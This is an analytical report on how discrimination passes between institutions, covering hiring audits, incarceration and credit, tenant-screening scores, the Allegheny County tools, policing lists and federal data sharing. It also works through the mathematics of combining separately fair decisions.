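How much this matters depends on the number of jobs available. Bohren and colleagues surveyed 107 hiring managers, who said that 55 percent of calls to inexperienced applicants led to an offer, with little difference by race. A white beginner would then get an offer from 14.1 percent of applications (0.256 × 0.55) and a Black beginner from 7.3 percent. If each application has an independent chance q of success, the chance of getting at least one offer from n applications is:

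1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Jobs to apply for | White beginners who find work | Black beginners who find work | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 7 |
| 8 | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 18 | 93% | 74% | 19 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 98% | 2 |

Discrimination by the first employer produces a large racial difference in experience for the next employer to see when the number of openings is moderate. Few people of either race gain experience when there is one opening, and nearly everyone does when there are 50. The median area in the study had eight openings.

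These figures can also be used to split the gap in offers into direct and systemic parts. The managers said that 71 percent of calls to experienced applicants led to an offer. With eight openings in the first round, 1,000 applications in the second round would bring white applicants about 197 offers and Black applicants about 127, a gap of 70. If the Black applicants had as much experience as the white applicants, they would get about 156. Lost experience therefore accounts for 29 offers of the gap, which is the systemic part, and the other 41 are the direct part.

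But the calculation can be done in the opposite order. If employers treated Black applicants as they treat white applicants with the same experience, Black applicants would get about 177 offers. The systemic part is then only 20 offers and the direct part is 50. The answers differ because experience helps Black applicants more than it helps white applicants. Bohren and colleagues accept that the order matters and suggest averaging the two results.

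This simplified calculation puts the systemic part at between 29 and 41 percent of the total. Bohren and colleagues estimate nearly 50 percent in a market with the median number of openings. The share depends on how the calculation is set up, but an ordinary audit misses a substantial part of the gap in each of these versions. Bohren and colleagues chose car businesses because earlier research had found an especially large racial gap there, so other industries may pass on a smaller one.

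The other field experiment concerned letters of recommendation for men and women in science and technology jobs. Real letters describe people with different achievements, so the researchers had a large language model write letters from résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. For example, the model described a man as having "independently spearheaded" projects and a woman as having "reliably developed" software. The researchers then showed résumés and letters to 296 hiring managers.

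Women with letters written for women scored 28.6 percent of a standard deviation lower on likelihood of hiring than men with letters written for men. The wording of the letters accounted for 26.6 of those 28.6 points. The wage managers expected to pay was 31.4 percent of a standard deviation lower for the women. The wording alone lowered it by 42.7 percent of a standard deviation, but this was partly offset because managers expected to pay women slightly more than men with the same letter, though not significantly so. The total gap can therefore understate the systemic part that harms a group when the direct part favours it.

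Baron and colleagues have since used the framework to study how racial discrimination carries through successive phases of Michigan's child welfare system, where one official's decision determines which cases the next official sees. Two other studies use it to estimate how much of a gap is due to systemic discrimination. Zivin and Singer estimate 75 percent for a racial gap in home values related to pollution, and Gawai and Foltz estimate 67 percent for an income gap between academics born in different countries. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each depends on which earlier decisions the researchers included.

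All of this work follows effects forwards through a chain. An iterated audit could in principle measure every link in a loop, but researchers would also have to test whether the last decision changes the conditions for the first. In the car-business experiment, that would mean testing whether rejection for a second job makes employers less willing to hire Black beginners.

### From jail to credit

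Aneja and Avenancio-León tried to measure the effect in both directions in their study of Harris County, Texas. They matched court records to credit files from 2006 and 2013 for about 100,000 people and used the random assignment of cases to judges to estimate the effect of jail or prison.

The method measures each judge's harshness by the share of the judge's other cases that end in incarceration. Suppose one judge locks up 60 percent of defendants and another 40 percent. If their defendants are otherwise alike but the harsher judge's later have credit scores 10 points lower on average, the extra 20 percent must account for the difference. Incarceration must have lowered their scores by 10 ÷ 0.2, or 50 points, on average. This result applies to people whose sentence depended on the judge, and not much to those whom every judge or no judge would have locked up.

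Incarceration lowered credit scores by 42 to 57 points, the chance of having a car loan by about 25 percentage points, and the chance of having a mortgage by 19 to 20 percentage points.

The direction of these effects is plausible, but the sizes of the loan effects are hard to believe. Only 25 percent of people in the full sample had a car loan, and 13 percent had a mortgage. For incarceration to reduce the number with a mortgage by 20 in every 100, the people whose sentence depended on the judge would have to be much more likely than the average defendant to have one. That may be partly true, but such a large difference seems unlikely.

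Several results suggest that the damage comes from missed payments and lost earnings. Each year behind bars lowered the score by about 32 points. Going to jail at all lowered it by an estimated 6.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Probation, which leaves people free to work, had no significant effect on scores. Incarceration also reduced estimated income by 25 to 29 percent.

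Former inmates made more applications relative to the number of accounts they held, so they were not simply choosing to borrow less, either. Aneja and Avenancio-León found little sign that lenders rejected people because of a criminal record. The link from court to bank therefore seems to need no shared data about crime, since a bank can pass on the effect of a sentence by responding to unpaid bills. The link also weakens with time, as credit scores rose sharply about seven years after the case, when old defaults and bankruptcies drop off a credit report.

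### From lost credit back to court

Aneja and Avenancio-León tested the return link using lenders' cut-off scores. Lenders do not publish these, so the researchers estimated them from one random part of the data and used the rest for the test. The estimated cut-offs were 652, 675, 718 and 760. Former inmates just below one of these scores were 18 percentage points more likely to reoffend than those just above. The effect was similar for drunk drivers, other offenders and people with no earlier arrest.

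This is the weaker half of the study. An 18-point rise is very large for a difference of a few points in a credit score, which changes only the chance of getting credit. The figure also combines two estimates with opposite signs. Being just below a cut-off reduced reoffending by 13 points among defendants who had not been incarcerated, and the effect was 31 points higher among former inmates, which gives the 18-point rise. It is not obvious why losing access to credit would make former inmates much more likely to offend and other defendants much less likely, so the 18-point estimate deserves some suspicion unless someone can explain the 13-point drop.

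If both halves are right, a rough calculation shows how strong the loop might be. Suppose losing access to a car loan has the same effect on reoffending as falling below a cut-off. Of 100 people sent to jail, 25 lose that access, which leads to 4.5 extra reoffenders. If six in ten of those go back to jail, the loop adds about three jail terms to the original 100. If jail instead pushed all 100 people below a cut-off, there would be 18 extra reoffenders and about 11 extra jail terms. Later rounds add little, so the 100 terms eventually become between 103 and 112. On these assumptions, the loop makes each jail sentence a little more damaging but is far too weak to keep itself going.

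The best comparison comes from *Revisiting the Lasting Impacts of Incarceration* (Humphries, Macaire and colleagues, 2025), which followed people in Virginia after their first felony conviction. The study matched those who were incarcerated with those who were not, using the type of offence and the official sentencing score, and compared how their lives changed. Seven years after sentencing, incarceration had reduced home ownership by 1.1 percentage points and car ownership by 2.7 points, or 12 and 18 percent of their levels before sentencing. Incarceration also reduced college enrolment.

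The Virginia data support a lasting link from prison to assets, though a much smaller one than the Texas loan figures suggest. They do not support the return link. Reoffending fell while people were locked up, with no lasting change afterward, and employment and earnings recovered. Humphries and colleagues report that most American studies of this kind find the same. In *The Impact of Incarceration on Employment, Earnings, and Tax Filing*, Garin, Koustas and colleagues (2024) found no sign of lower employment or wages beyond five years in the two states they studied.

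This does not quite refute the loop, because prison might raise reoffending by damaging credit and lower it equally in some other way. The samples also differ, since everyone in the Virginia study had committed a felony, whereas 78 percent of the Texas cases were misdemeanours. Harris County may also be unusual. Using court data from the same county, Michael Mueller-Smith found that each additional year of incarceration made felony defendants 5.6 percentage points more likely to face new charges in any given quarter after release. Humphries and colleagues call his study a notable exception.

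The Texas study still appears to be a working paper after five years. EconPapers' *Details about Carlos FERNANDO Avenancio-Leon*, updated in August 2026, lists no journal version. A claim that depends on the return link therefore relies, for now, on one unpublished estimate with an odd feature, though lack of publication doesn't make the results wrong.

### How much of the racial gap this explains

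In Harris County, most of the racial difference arises before a judge is involved. Black people's share of defendants is about twice their share of the population. Among those arrested, Aneja and Avenancio-León report incarceration rates of 23.6 percent for Black people and 19.4 percent for white people, a much smaller difference. Random assignment can't explain why more Black residents end up in court, because it begins only after the charge. The main results also combine all races, so they don't show whether the same sentence damages a Black defendant's credit more than a white defendant's.

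If prison lowers everyone's score by the same number of points, it creates a racial gap only because a larger share of Black people have been imprisoned. Humphries and colleagues cite an estimate that 15 percent of Black men have served time in prison. If each of them lost 50 points, the average score for Black men would fall by 7.5 points. Even if no white man had ever been to prison, that would be a small part of the roughly 100-point gap that Bakker and colleagues found between Black and white adults.

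The calculation leaves out people who have been to jail but not prison, and any harm to relatives' finances. It might be off by a factor of two, but it is a useful check on the claim that imprisonment explains the racial gap in credit, because an effect can be severe for the people it touches and still explain little of the average difference between groups. An average loss of 7.5 points could include people who cannot get a car loan and need the car to reach work.

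### Weaker evidence on other links

Many studies compare people with and without criminal records, which is easier than finding a random change. *Financial Well-being and Inclusion of Justice Involved Populations* (Dasgupta, Fernandez and Lloro, 2026) used Federal Reserve surveys of 19,680 adults and linked about 11,000 of them to a credit file. The last column of the table adjusts for age, sex, race, education, household and state.

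| History | Credit score above 660 | Adjusted difference from people with no record |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 81% | |
| Arrested, never convicted | 69% | 6 points lower |
| Convicted, no prison | 58% | 10 points lower |
| Prison | 39% | 21 points lower |

The last row doesn't establish that prison lowers scores, because people who were arrested but never convicted also have lower scores, and they served no prison sentence. Some had probably been short of money before the arrest. Others may have lost a job or paid for a lawyer because of it. The survey doesn't record when the arrest or sentence took place, so we can't tell these explanations apart, and Dasgupta and colleagues present their results as associations.

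The survey gives some support to the sampling loop, in which people stop applying because they expect a refusal. Among adults who had not applied for credit in the past year, 32 percent of former prisoners had wanted it, compared with 9 percent of people with no record. Their pessimism was realistic, since 70 percent of the former prisoners who did apply had been turned down at least once, compared with 22 percent of applicants with no record.

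Unadjusted comparisons can produce very large differences. In Baltimore, the Samuel DuBois Cook Center (2023) found that people in households with a history of incarceration had credit scores about 250 points lower than white people in households without one. That gap combines the effect of incarceration with those of race, income and all other differences between the two kinds of household. Only 51 respondents were from Black households with a history of incarceration.

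Policing can affect people's finances even when no one is jailed. According to Aneja and Avenancio-León's summary, Steven Mello found that traffic fines worsen several measures of financial distress. If police stop Black drivers more often, fines will pass part of that difference on to credit. Mello's finding covers only the path from fines to distress. A loop would also require distress to lead to more stops or fines, for instance because a driver cannot afford to repair a broken tail light.

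Evidence on the path from credit to work is mixed. In *Employer Credit Checks*, the economists Dean Corbae and Andrew Glover model a labour market in which productive workers are also less likely to default, so employers have a sensible reason to look at credit reports. Unemployed workers with bad credit then take longer to find a job, and they cannot repair their credit without one. Suppose job seekers with good credit have a 20 percent chance of finding work each month, and those with bad credit have a 10 percent chance. The average wait is five months with good credit and ten with bad credit, and the extra five months without wages are likely to lead to more missed payments.

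The logic is sound, and the employer's rule is locally neutral. But Dobbie and colleagues (2020) tested a closely related link and found little effect. They used tax data to follow people whose bankruptcy record disappeared from their credit report. According to Aneja and Avenancio-León, credit scores rose a great deal, while employment and earnings hardly changed. If most employers took bad credit very seriously, more people should have found work once the record was gone. Some of them may already have had jobs, so the result does not rule out a trap for the unemployed, but it makes a large effect of credit scores on employment in general unlikely.

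The table lists the links between institutions that someone has estimated or modeled. A link can be well supported even if nobody has shown that it is part of a feedback loop.

| Link | Estimate | Design | Strength of the evidence | Is the return path shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job to later hiring (Bohren and colleagues) | Nearly half of the later racial gap is systemic in a typical market | Fictitious applications, plus a survey of managers | Good for these firms; the exact share depends on the method | No |
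| Incarceration to credit (Aneja and Avenancio-León) | Scores fall by 42 to 57 points | Random assignment to judges | Good on direction, less so on size | Yes, but see the next row |
| Lost credit to reoffending (Aneja and Avenancio-León) | 18 points more reoffending among former inmates | Estimated credit cut-offs | Weak; one county and higher scorers only | This is the return path |
| Incarceration to assets (Humphries and colleagues) | Home ownership falls by 1.1 points and car ownership by 2.7 | Matched defendants followed over time | Good | No; reoffending shows no lasting change |
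| Bankruptcy flag to work (Dobbie and colleagues) | Large rise in scores, little change in employment | Removal of the flag, with tax records | Good evidence that the link is small | No |
| Traffic fines to financial distress (Mello) | Several measures get worse | Changes in finances over time | Moderate | No |
| Criminal record to credit (Dasgupta and colleagues) | Former prisoners are 21 points less likely to score above 660 | Survey with statistical controls | Weak as evidence of cause | No |
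| Bad credit to unemployment and back (Corbae and Glover) | A possible trap | Economic model | Shows that the loop could exist | Built into the model |

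## Tracing data shared between police, credit, housing and welfare systems

Researchers have measured only a few links between institutions. It is often hard to find out even which records go where in the systems that police, landlords and welfare offices already use. Much of what the public knows comes from lawsuits and journalists.

In several of these cases, one system bases decisions on another's output, treating it as a fact about a person. A landlord does this when using a credit score to assess an applicant. Whether the systems also learn from each other's outputs is a separate question.

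### Border Patrol's targeting teams

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* revealed that the US Border Patrol has units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. The teams analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers without suspecting them of a specific crime.

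The details come from one prosecution, of a man stopped while driving across Montana in May 2026. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, a Border Patrol analyst had searched restricted police databases, found financial patterns that the analyst associated with drug dealing, and checked the man's arrest and criminal history. The analyst alerted a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant, who stopped the car and gave an obstructed license plate as the reason. Officers tested the driver's blood and charged him with driving under the influence, and the authorities later added a charge of possessing marijuana with intent to distribute it. *The Highway Tip Sheet*, from the newsletter Uncovered Investigates (2026), notes that the outcome of the charges is unknown. The federal role became known only because the evidence included a document by the analyst.

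Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency, would not tell 404 Media which financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants. 404 Media identified teams in two of the agency's 20 sectors, and CBP declined to say whether there are more. CBP says the work complies with the law and privacy protections. *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, by the American privacy group EPIC, adds that CBP has refused to explain how it got the records.

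One possible source is TRAC, a database of money transfers. By early 2021, 12,000 people at 600 law enforcement agencies had access to it without needing a warrant, according to NACDL's *Challenging the Warrantless Bulk Surveillance of Money Transfer Records*. Immigration agents have used wire-transfer records before, including in the case of a man in Hawaii whose only charge was re-entering the country after deportation (The Intercept, 2025). But no published evidence connects TRAC to the targeting teams.

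Any racial pattern is also unknown, but a related Border Patrol programme suggests how one could arise. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes an algorithm that uses license plate cameras to flag unusual routes. People review the flags and may ask local police to stop the car. In Texas, police stopped a delivery driver this way and arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor said the money came from customers in Latino communities who usually pay in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the company's owner estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees. A rule that treats large sums of cash as suspicious will affect some communities more than others even if ethnicity is not part of the rule, though one arrest cannot show how large that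 difference is.

So far, data seems to flow only one way through the targeting teams, from financial records to police. A loop through the banks would require police activity to affect how banks treat customers, such as a bank closing an account after a police inquiry, and nobody has reported that. A shorter loop through arrest records is more plausible. The analyst in the Montana case looked at the driver's arrest history, so an arrest after one tip could make the same person look more suspicious next time.

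That loop would be stronger if successful searches were recorded more often than failed ones. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the license plate programme found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A sheriff's deputy who searched a car for more than an hour and found nothing said this happens "nine times out of 10". If an analyst hears mainly about the arrests, the method will seem better than it is.

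### Credit, eviction and criminal records in tenant screening

American landlords often buy reports on applicants from screening companies. SafeRent Solutions, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, sells the SafeRent Score, which runs from 200 to 800. Judge Kelley's summary of a lawsuit against the company, in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), lists credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions among the score's inputs, but not criminal records. Each landlord chooses a minimum score but cannot change the formula or see how much each factor counts.

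Two Black women with housing vouchers sued in 2022. A voucher is a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent directly to the landlord. One plaintiff, Mary Louis, had a voucher for about 69 percent of her rent. A management company rejected her because of her score and told her it did not accept appeals. According to the complaint, she then had to rent a more expensive apartment in a high-crime area.

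Her account resembles the last step in the invented city, where rejected tenants moved to a district with more police. It also suggests a second loop, in which someone who pays more rent after a refusal may fall behind and be evicted, and the eviction lowers their next score. NCLC's *Amended Complaint* (2022) says that the other plaintiff's score was based partly on a past eviction, so eviction records do affect later scores. Nobody has shown how often a low score leads to an eviction.

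The score is not obviously a locally neutral rule for these tenants, because it ignores the voucher. Housing vouchers cover more than 73 percent of the rent on average, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein. At that average, the housing authority pays about $1,095 of a $1,500 rent and the tenant owes about $405. A missed phone bill might help predict whether the tenant will pay the $405, but it helps very little in predicting whether the housing authority will pay the rest.

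The evidence on race mostly concerns what goes into the score. The complaint cites median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers in October 2021. These figures make a racial gap in SafeRent Scores likely, but they don't show how many more Black applicants landlords rejected. The judge let the housing discrimination claims proceed in July 2023, but the two sides settled before fully exchanging evidence, so no trial tested the score's effect.

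SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million, including legal fees, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (2024) sets out the other terms. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords in Massachusetts a score for applicants with vouchers unless an independent organization has validated the score for such applicants. The company can still send landlords the underlying information, so a landlord can still reject an applicant because of their credit history.

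CrimSAFE, another product from the same company, searches criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions for matches to the landlord's criteria. The landlord decides which offences matter and how far back to look. In 2016 a landlord in Connecticut used it to check Mikhail Arroyo, who had a serious brain injury and wanted to move in with his mother. The search found a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, and the landlord rejected him. His mother did not learn the reason for months, and the on-site manager's version of the report showed only that a record existed. Pennsylvania later dropped the charge. Arroyo got the apartment more than a year after the rejection.

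An unproven accusation in one state kept a man out of housing in another. His mother sued the screening company, arguing that such refusals disproportionately affect Hispanic applicants. In February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026) that the Fair Housing Act can apply to screening companies. But it found that this company did not cause the refusal, because the landlord had set the criteria and made the decision.

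SafeRent had tried a similar defence in Massachusetts, where its lawyers argued that landlords make the final decision (ABC News, *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*). That argument is weaker for the SafeRent Score, whose formula landlords cannot change, than for CrimSAFE, whose settings they choose. In practice, though, each party can shift responsibility to the other. The Connecticut landlord told a state commission that it did not know the facts behind criminal findings because it trusted the company's reports.

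### Cascading algorithmic bias

In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) examined 15 American lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions. They use "cascading algorithmic bias", their own term rather than the regulators', for discrimination that passes from one score into other systems that use it. Their main example is a credit score that reflects the effects of redlining and then influences hiring, insurance prices and housing.

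An investigator has to show that the first score is biased, that the second system uses it, and that this use changes people's outcomes. Each step may require another company's data. Many scoring formulas are secret, companies often keep poor records or withhold them, and people may not know that an algorithm was used to evaluate them. Chien and colleagues also report that investigators have no established method for measuring how a bias changes as it passes through several systems.

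Even a careful investigation of one company can miss disparities that originate outside it. New York's financial regulator examined complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women. It found no unlawful discrimination, and the bank could explain the disputed decisions by factors such as credit score, debt and missed payments. That is good evidence about the bank, but it leaves open whether the credit scores themselves reflected a disparity between men and women that began elsewhere.

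A cascade can multiply the original discrimination, as Chien and colleagues write, but simply reusing a score has a different effect. Suppose a landlord, an insurer and an employer each reject 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, using either one shared score or three unrelated scores.

| | One shared score | Three unrelated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by all three, group A | 20% | 0.8% |
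| Rejected by all three, group B | 40% | 6.4% |
| Rejected at least once, group A | 20% | 48.8% |
| Rejected at least once, group B | 40% | 78.4% |

People in group A average 0.6 rejections and people in group B average 1.2, whether or not the institutions share a score. With a shared score, the same people receive all the rejections. The gap between the groups in the share of people rejected by every institution therefore rises from 5.6 to 20 percentage points, although no institution has become stricter. An audit of a single institution would find the same 20-point gap in both cases.

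A cascade becomes a feedback loop only if a later outcome affects the first score. Insurance prices might affect someone's ability to pay other bills, and so their credit, but the 15 legal actions do not establish such a complete loop.

### Allegheny County's child-welfare and housing tools

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, keeps records from many public services in one data warehouse. Two statistical tools use these records, and a high score on one has the opposite consequence of a high score on the other.

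The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since 2016, helps staff decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. It estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. The first version used records from child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation, mental health services and public benefits. Virginia Eubanks objected in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that families who rely on public services leave many more records than richer families who pay for private treatment.

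This tool's scores can affect its later inputs, because an investigation creates a child-welfare record that the tool reads if somebody reports the family again. The size of this effect is uncertain, and so is the tool's effect on racial gaps. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues found in 2022 that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. Staff who could overrule it reduced the gap to 9 points. Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues, who included one of the tool's developers, compared decisions before and after its introduction and found that racial gaps narrowed. These findings can both be right, since staff might produce smaller gaps with the tool than without it, even if the algorithm alone would produce larger ones.

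The Allegheny Housing Assessment, introduced in 2020, helps decide which homeless people get supportive housing first. According to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024), three models estimate the chance that, within a year, a person will go to jail, enter hospital for a mental health or addiction problem, or visit an emergency room at least four times. Their inputs include jail, court, health and child-welfare records, but not race. The county combines the three estimates into a score from 1 to 10, and a higher score means higher priority.

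A jail record that would count against someone at a bank or rental office can therefore help them here. If supportive housing then keeps people out of jail, the result is a balancing loop. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether supportive housing has this effect.

The county had hoped to improve on its old questionnaire, which gave Black clients an average score of 7.5 out of 16 and white clients 8.4. The new scores were much closer, and slightly higher for Black clients, but the gap in service did not narrow. After the change, the share of clients who enrolled with a housing provider rose from 14.5 to 19.5 percent among Black clients and from 17.6 to 23.3 percent among white clients, so the gap went from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points.

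Much of the enrollment gap between white and Black clients comes from a backup questionnaire for people with too little data in the warehouse. Staff used it for 24.5 percent of white clients and 11.8 percent of Black clients, mainly because the warehouse held less data on white clients. Among people who took it, 30.0 percent of white clients and 15.4 percent of Black clients enrolled with a provider. A rough calculation from these figures puts the gap among everyone else at only about one percentage point.

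When a homeless person in Allegheny County has both scores, the county uses the higher one. This gives people with both scores a considerable advantage, because the two scores are essentially unrelated. If each score were equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, a single score would average 5.5 and the higher of two would average 7.15. Having little data on file can therefore give a homeless person a second chance at a high score, although it hurts a borrower at a bank. The rule still has a reasonable purpose, since the main score can be too low when data are missing.

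Cheng and colleagues are cautious about the cause. White clients who took the backup questionnaire may have met more of the other conditions for housing, such as long-term homelessness, and only 399 people took it. The new tool also arrived during the COVID-19 pandemic. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the tool narrowed the gap among the highest-risk clients, as the raw figures suggest. The finding that the tool failed to close the overall gap is more credible because one of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool.

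### Lists of people in Pasco County and London

In 2020 the *Tampa Bay Times* reported that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of people it considered likely to offend. People gained points for being suspects and for arrests, even if prosecutors dropped the charges. Analysts made the final selection. Deputies then visited people on the list repeatedly, often without evidence of a new crime, and fined families for things like tall grass. A former deputy said the instruction was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue".

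The points led to visits, the visits led to arrests, and the arrests added points. This feedback loop was direct and did not require any other institution to take part.

The sheriff's office had a second list, of more than 400 schoolchildren. Staff compiled it by combining police records with grades, attendance and discipline records from the school district and histories of abuse from the state's child-welfare agency. A child could therefore look like a future criminal partly because they had been abused. The office said it used this list only to help school-based officers offer support, and that the list was separate from the home-visit programme. If so, the school records did not lead to the visits, and a map should show the two lists as separate systems.

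School discipline falls more heavily on Black children across the United States, so a racial gap on the school list is plausible, but the case became notorious for harassment rather than for a measured racial gap. The sheriff's office has since ended the home visits. In a 2024 settlement, it admitted that the programme had violated people's constitutional rights.

London's Gangs Matrix had a much clearer racial pattern. The Metropolitan Police set up this database of suspected gang members after the 2011 riots and rated each person red, amber or green, based on police records and intelligence. Amnesty International's *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) reported that 78 percent of the roughly 3,800 people on it were Black, compared with 13 percent of London's population and 27 percent of the people the police held responsible for serious youth violence. The second comparison is more useful because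 it allows for some difference in offending, although it too relies on police figures.

Police shared the Matrix database with councils, housing providers, schools and job centres. Amnesty described a family who received a letter threatening eviction unless their son left his gang, more than a year after he had died. In 2017 a council officer in the London borough of Newham sent an unredacted version with 203 names to 44 people, and the UK's data protection regulator later fined the council £145,000. The regulator also found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders.

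The partner agencies could also give the police intelligence about people on the list. A housing officer might hear from the police that a tenant was a gang member, treat later complaints about the tenant as gang activity, and report them back. The police could then mistake those reports for independent confirmation of their own suspicion. The arrangement created this risk, but nobody has measured how often it happened.

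In 2022 the police settled a legal challenge and accepted that the Matrix had operated unlawfully and that Black people were overrepresented on it. They replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment in 2024.

### Joining US federal databases

Pasco and London shared records under local agreements, but since 2025 the US government has been trying to connect databases nationally. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with each other and to obtain data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud, but immigration enforcement became one of the main uses.

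The law does limit such sharing. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what agencies may disclose, although it has many exceptions, and tax records have stronger protection. Courts have mostly considered one set of records at a time:

- **Social Security.** In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump created to cut spending, to use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued.
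- **Tax.** The Internal Revenue Service agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of people they were looking for. One federal judge in Washington refused to block the agreement in May 2025. In November another judge halted the sharing, after the service had handed over about 47,000 addresses.
- **Medicaid.** A judge in California first stopped immigration authorities from using data from this public health insurance programme in the states that had sued. In December 2025 the judge allowed them to use basic details such as addresses, but not medical information.

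These were mostly preliminary rulings, and none decided whether the government may build a single database about everyone. At the start of 2026, whether an agency could use a record depended on the kind of record, who wanted it and sometimes which state it came from.

*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes ELITE, software that Palantir made for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. ELITE combines government and commercial records to map possible targets for deportation, and gives each address a confidence score. In an Oregon case, an officer testified that a raid had been based on a lead from ELITE, and said he did not know what data its recommendations were based on.

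Such a tool will disproportionately affect Latinos, because most people living in the country without authorization are Latino. That alone does not show that the data or the score add to the disparity. To find out, a researcher would need to know whether the tool gives officers the wrong address more often in some communities than in others.

The return path could weaken the system rather than strengthen it. People who fear that a health record will lead officers to their home may stop enrolling in health programmes or give an old address. The data would then be less useful for both enforcement and running the programmes.

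### Models, lists and analysts

Not all of these systems are AI. The Allegheny tools are statistical models trained on past cases. CrimSAFE is a filter, and the Gangs Matrix was a list with a scoring formula. In Montana, the known documents show a person searching databases. The word "predictive" in the team's name does not establish that a model picked out the driver first.

| System | What makes the selection | What returns | Evidence of a racial gap |
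|---|---|---|---|
| Border Patrol teams | An analyst; any use of a model is unknown | Possibly arrest records; nothing known from banks | None published |
| SafeRent Score | A scoring formula and the landlord's cut-off | Eviction records | A gap in credit scores; the effect on refusals is untested |
| CrimSAFE | A filter that the landlord sets | Nothing shown | Alleged; the appeal turned on who caused the refusal |
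| Allegheny child-welfare tool | A statistical model, with staff who can overrule it | Records of investigations | Mixed |
| Allegheny housing tool | Three statistical models, with a backup questionnaire | Possibly fewer jail stays | A gap in service that did not narrow |
| Pasco home visits | A points system and analysts | Arrests | Not established |
| Gangs Matrix | Police intelligence and a scoring formula | Intelligence from partner agencies | Large |
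| ELITE | Software that scores addresses | Possibly less complete data | Uneven by ethnicity; any added error is unmeasured |

The simplest methods produced the clearest feedback loop, in Pasco, and the clearest racial gap, in London. Neither depended on machine learning, so a more accurate model would not necessarily have fixed either problem. In Pasco, a model trained on the same arrests would still have sent deputies to the same homes, and their visits would have led to new arrests.

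The method matters more when someone tries to find the fault, because an engineer can rerun a statistical model on old cases but can't rerun an analyst's hunch. Cheng and colleagues reran a model this way when they calculated housing scores for people assessed before the tool existed. An outside investigator of the Montana stop would need a log of every person the analyst looked up, including those the analyst decided to leave alone.

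## Checking whether models learn from or decide on other models' outputs

A SafeRent Score is a decision input when a landlord uses it to judge an applicant, and a training input if a developer trains new software on old scores. When many landlords buy the same score, they make mistakes about the same people, even if no landlord's decision affects another's. Each of these arrangements needs its own check, though people often describe them all as AI systems reinforcing one another's bias.

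| Arrangement | Example | How to check for it | Can it close a loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision input | A landlord reads a credit score | Change the score, keep the applicant the same, and see whether the decision changes | Yes, if the decision later affects the score |
| Training input | A résumé screener learns from an older screener's choices | Retrain without the model-made data and compare | Yes, if the new choices become training data in turn |
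| Shared model | Three lenders use the same software | Count the people all three reject, and compare with what independent decisions would give | Not by itself |

### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Suppose an employer uses one program to screen résumés and a second to score interviews of those who pass. Each program might be fair when tested alone while the combination favours one group. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example. Half of group A is highly qualified and always passes a test, and the other half is poorly qualified and passes half the time. Everyone in group B has medium qualifications and passes 75 percent of the time. Any single test therefore passes 75 percent of each group. The table extends the example to several tests, assuming that a person's result on one test does not affect their result on the next.

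| What an applicant must do | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one test | 75% | 75% |
| Pass both of two tests | 62.5% | 56.25% |
| Pass all of five tests | 51.6% | 23.7% |
| Pass at least one of two tests | 87.5% | 93.75% |

A person's chance of passing twice is the square of their chance of passing once. In group A the squares are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625. In group B the square is 0.75², or 0.5625. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so requiring two passes favours the group whose members differ more. Requiring only one pass in two attempts favours the group whose members differ less.

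The interview program gives each person the same chance of passing that the résumé program did. An auditor could easily think it is biased, though, because it passes 83 percent of group A and 75 percent of group B among the people who passed the résumé program.

Whether this gap is unfair is debatable, since everyone's chance still depends only on qualifications. Dwork and Ilvento treat the version where one pass is enough as something of a technicality, because it brings individuals' chances closer together. Requiring both passes widens the gap between highly qualified and medium applicants from 25 percentage points after one test to about 44 after two.

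Their main standard for individuals is that people who are similar for the purpose at hand should have similar chances. Decisions that each meet this standard can also violate it when combined. Suppose every college would admit one student with a 30 percent chance and a slightly weaker student with a 20 percent chance, and the standard allows a difference of 10 points. If both apply to two colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 51 and 36 percent, a difference of 15 points. With ten colleges, the chances are 97 and 89 percent, which is within the limit again.

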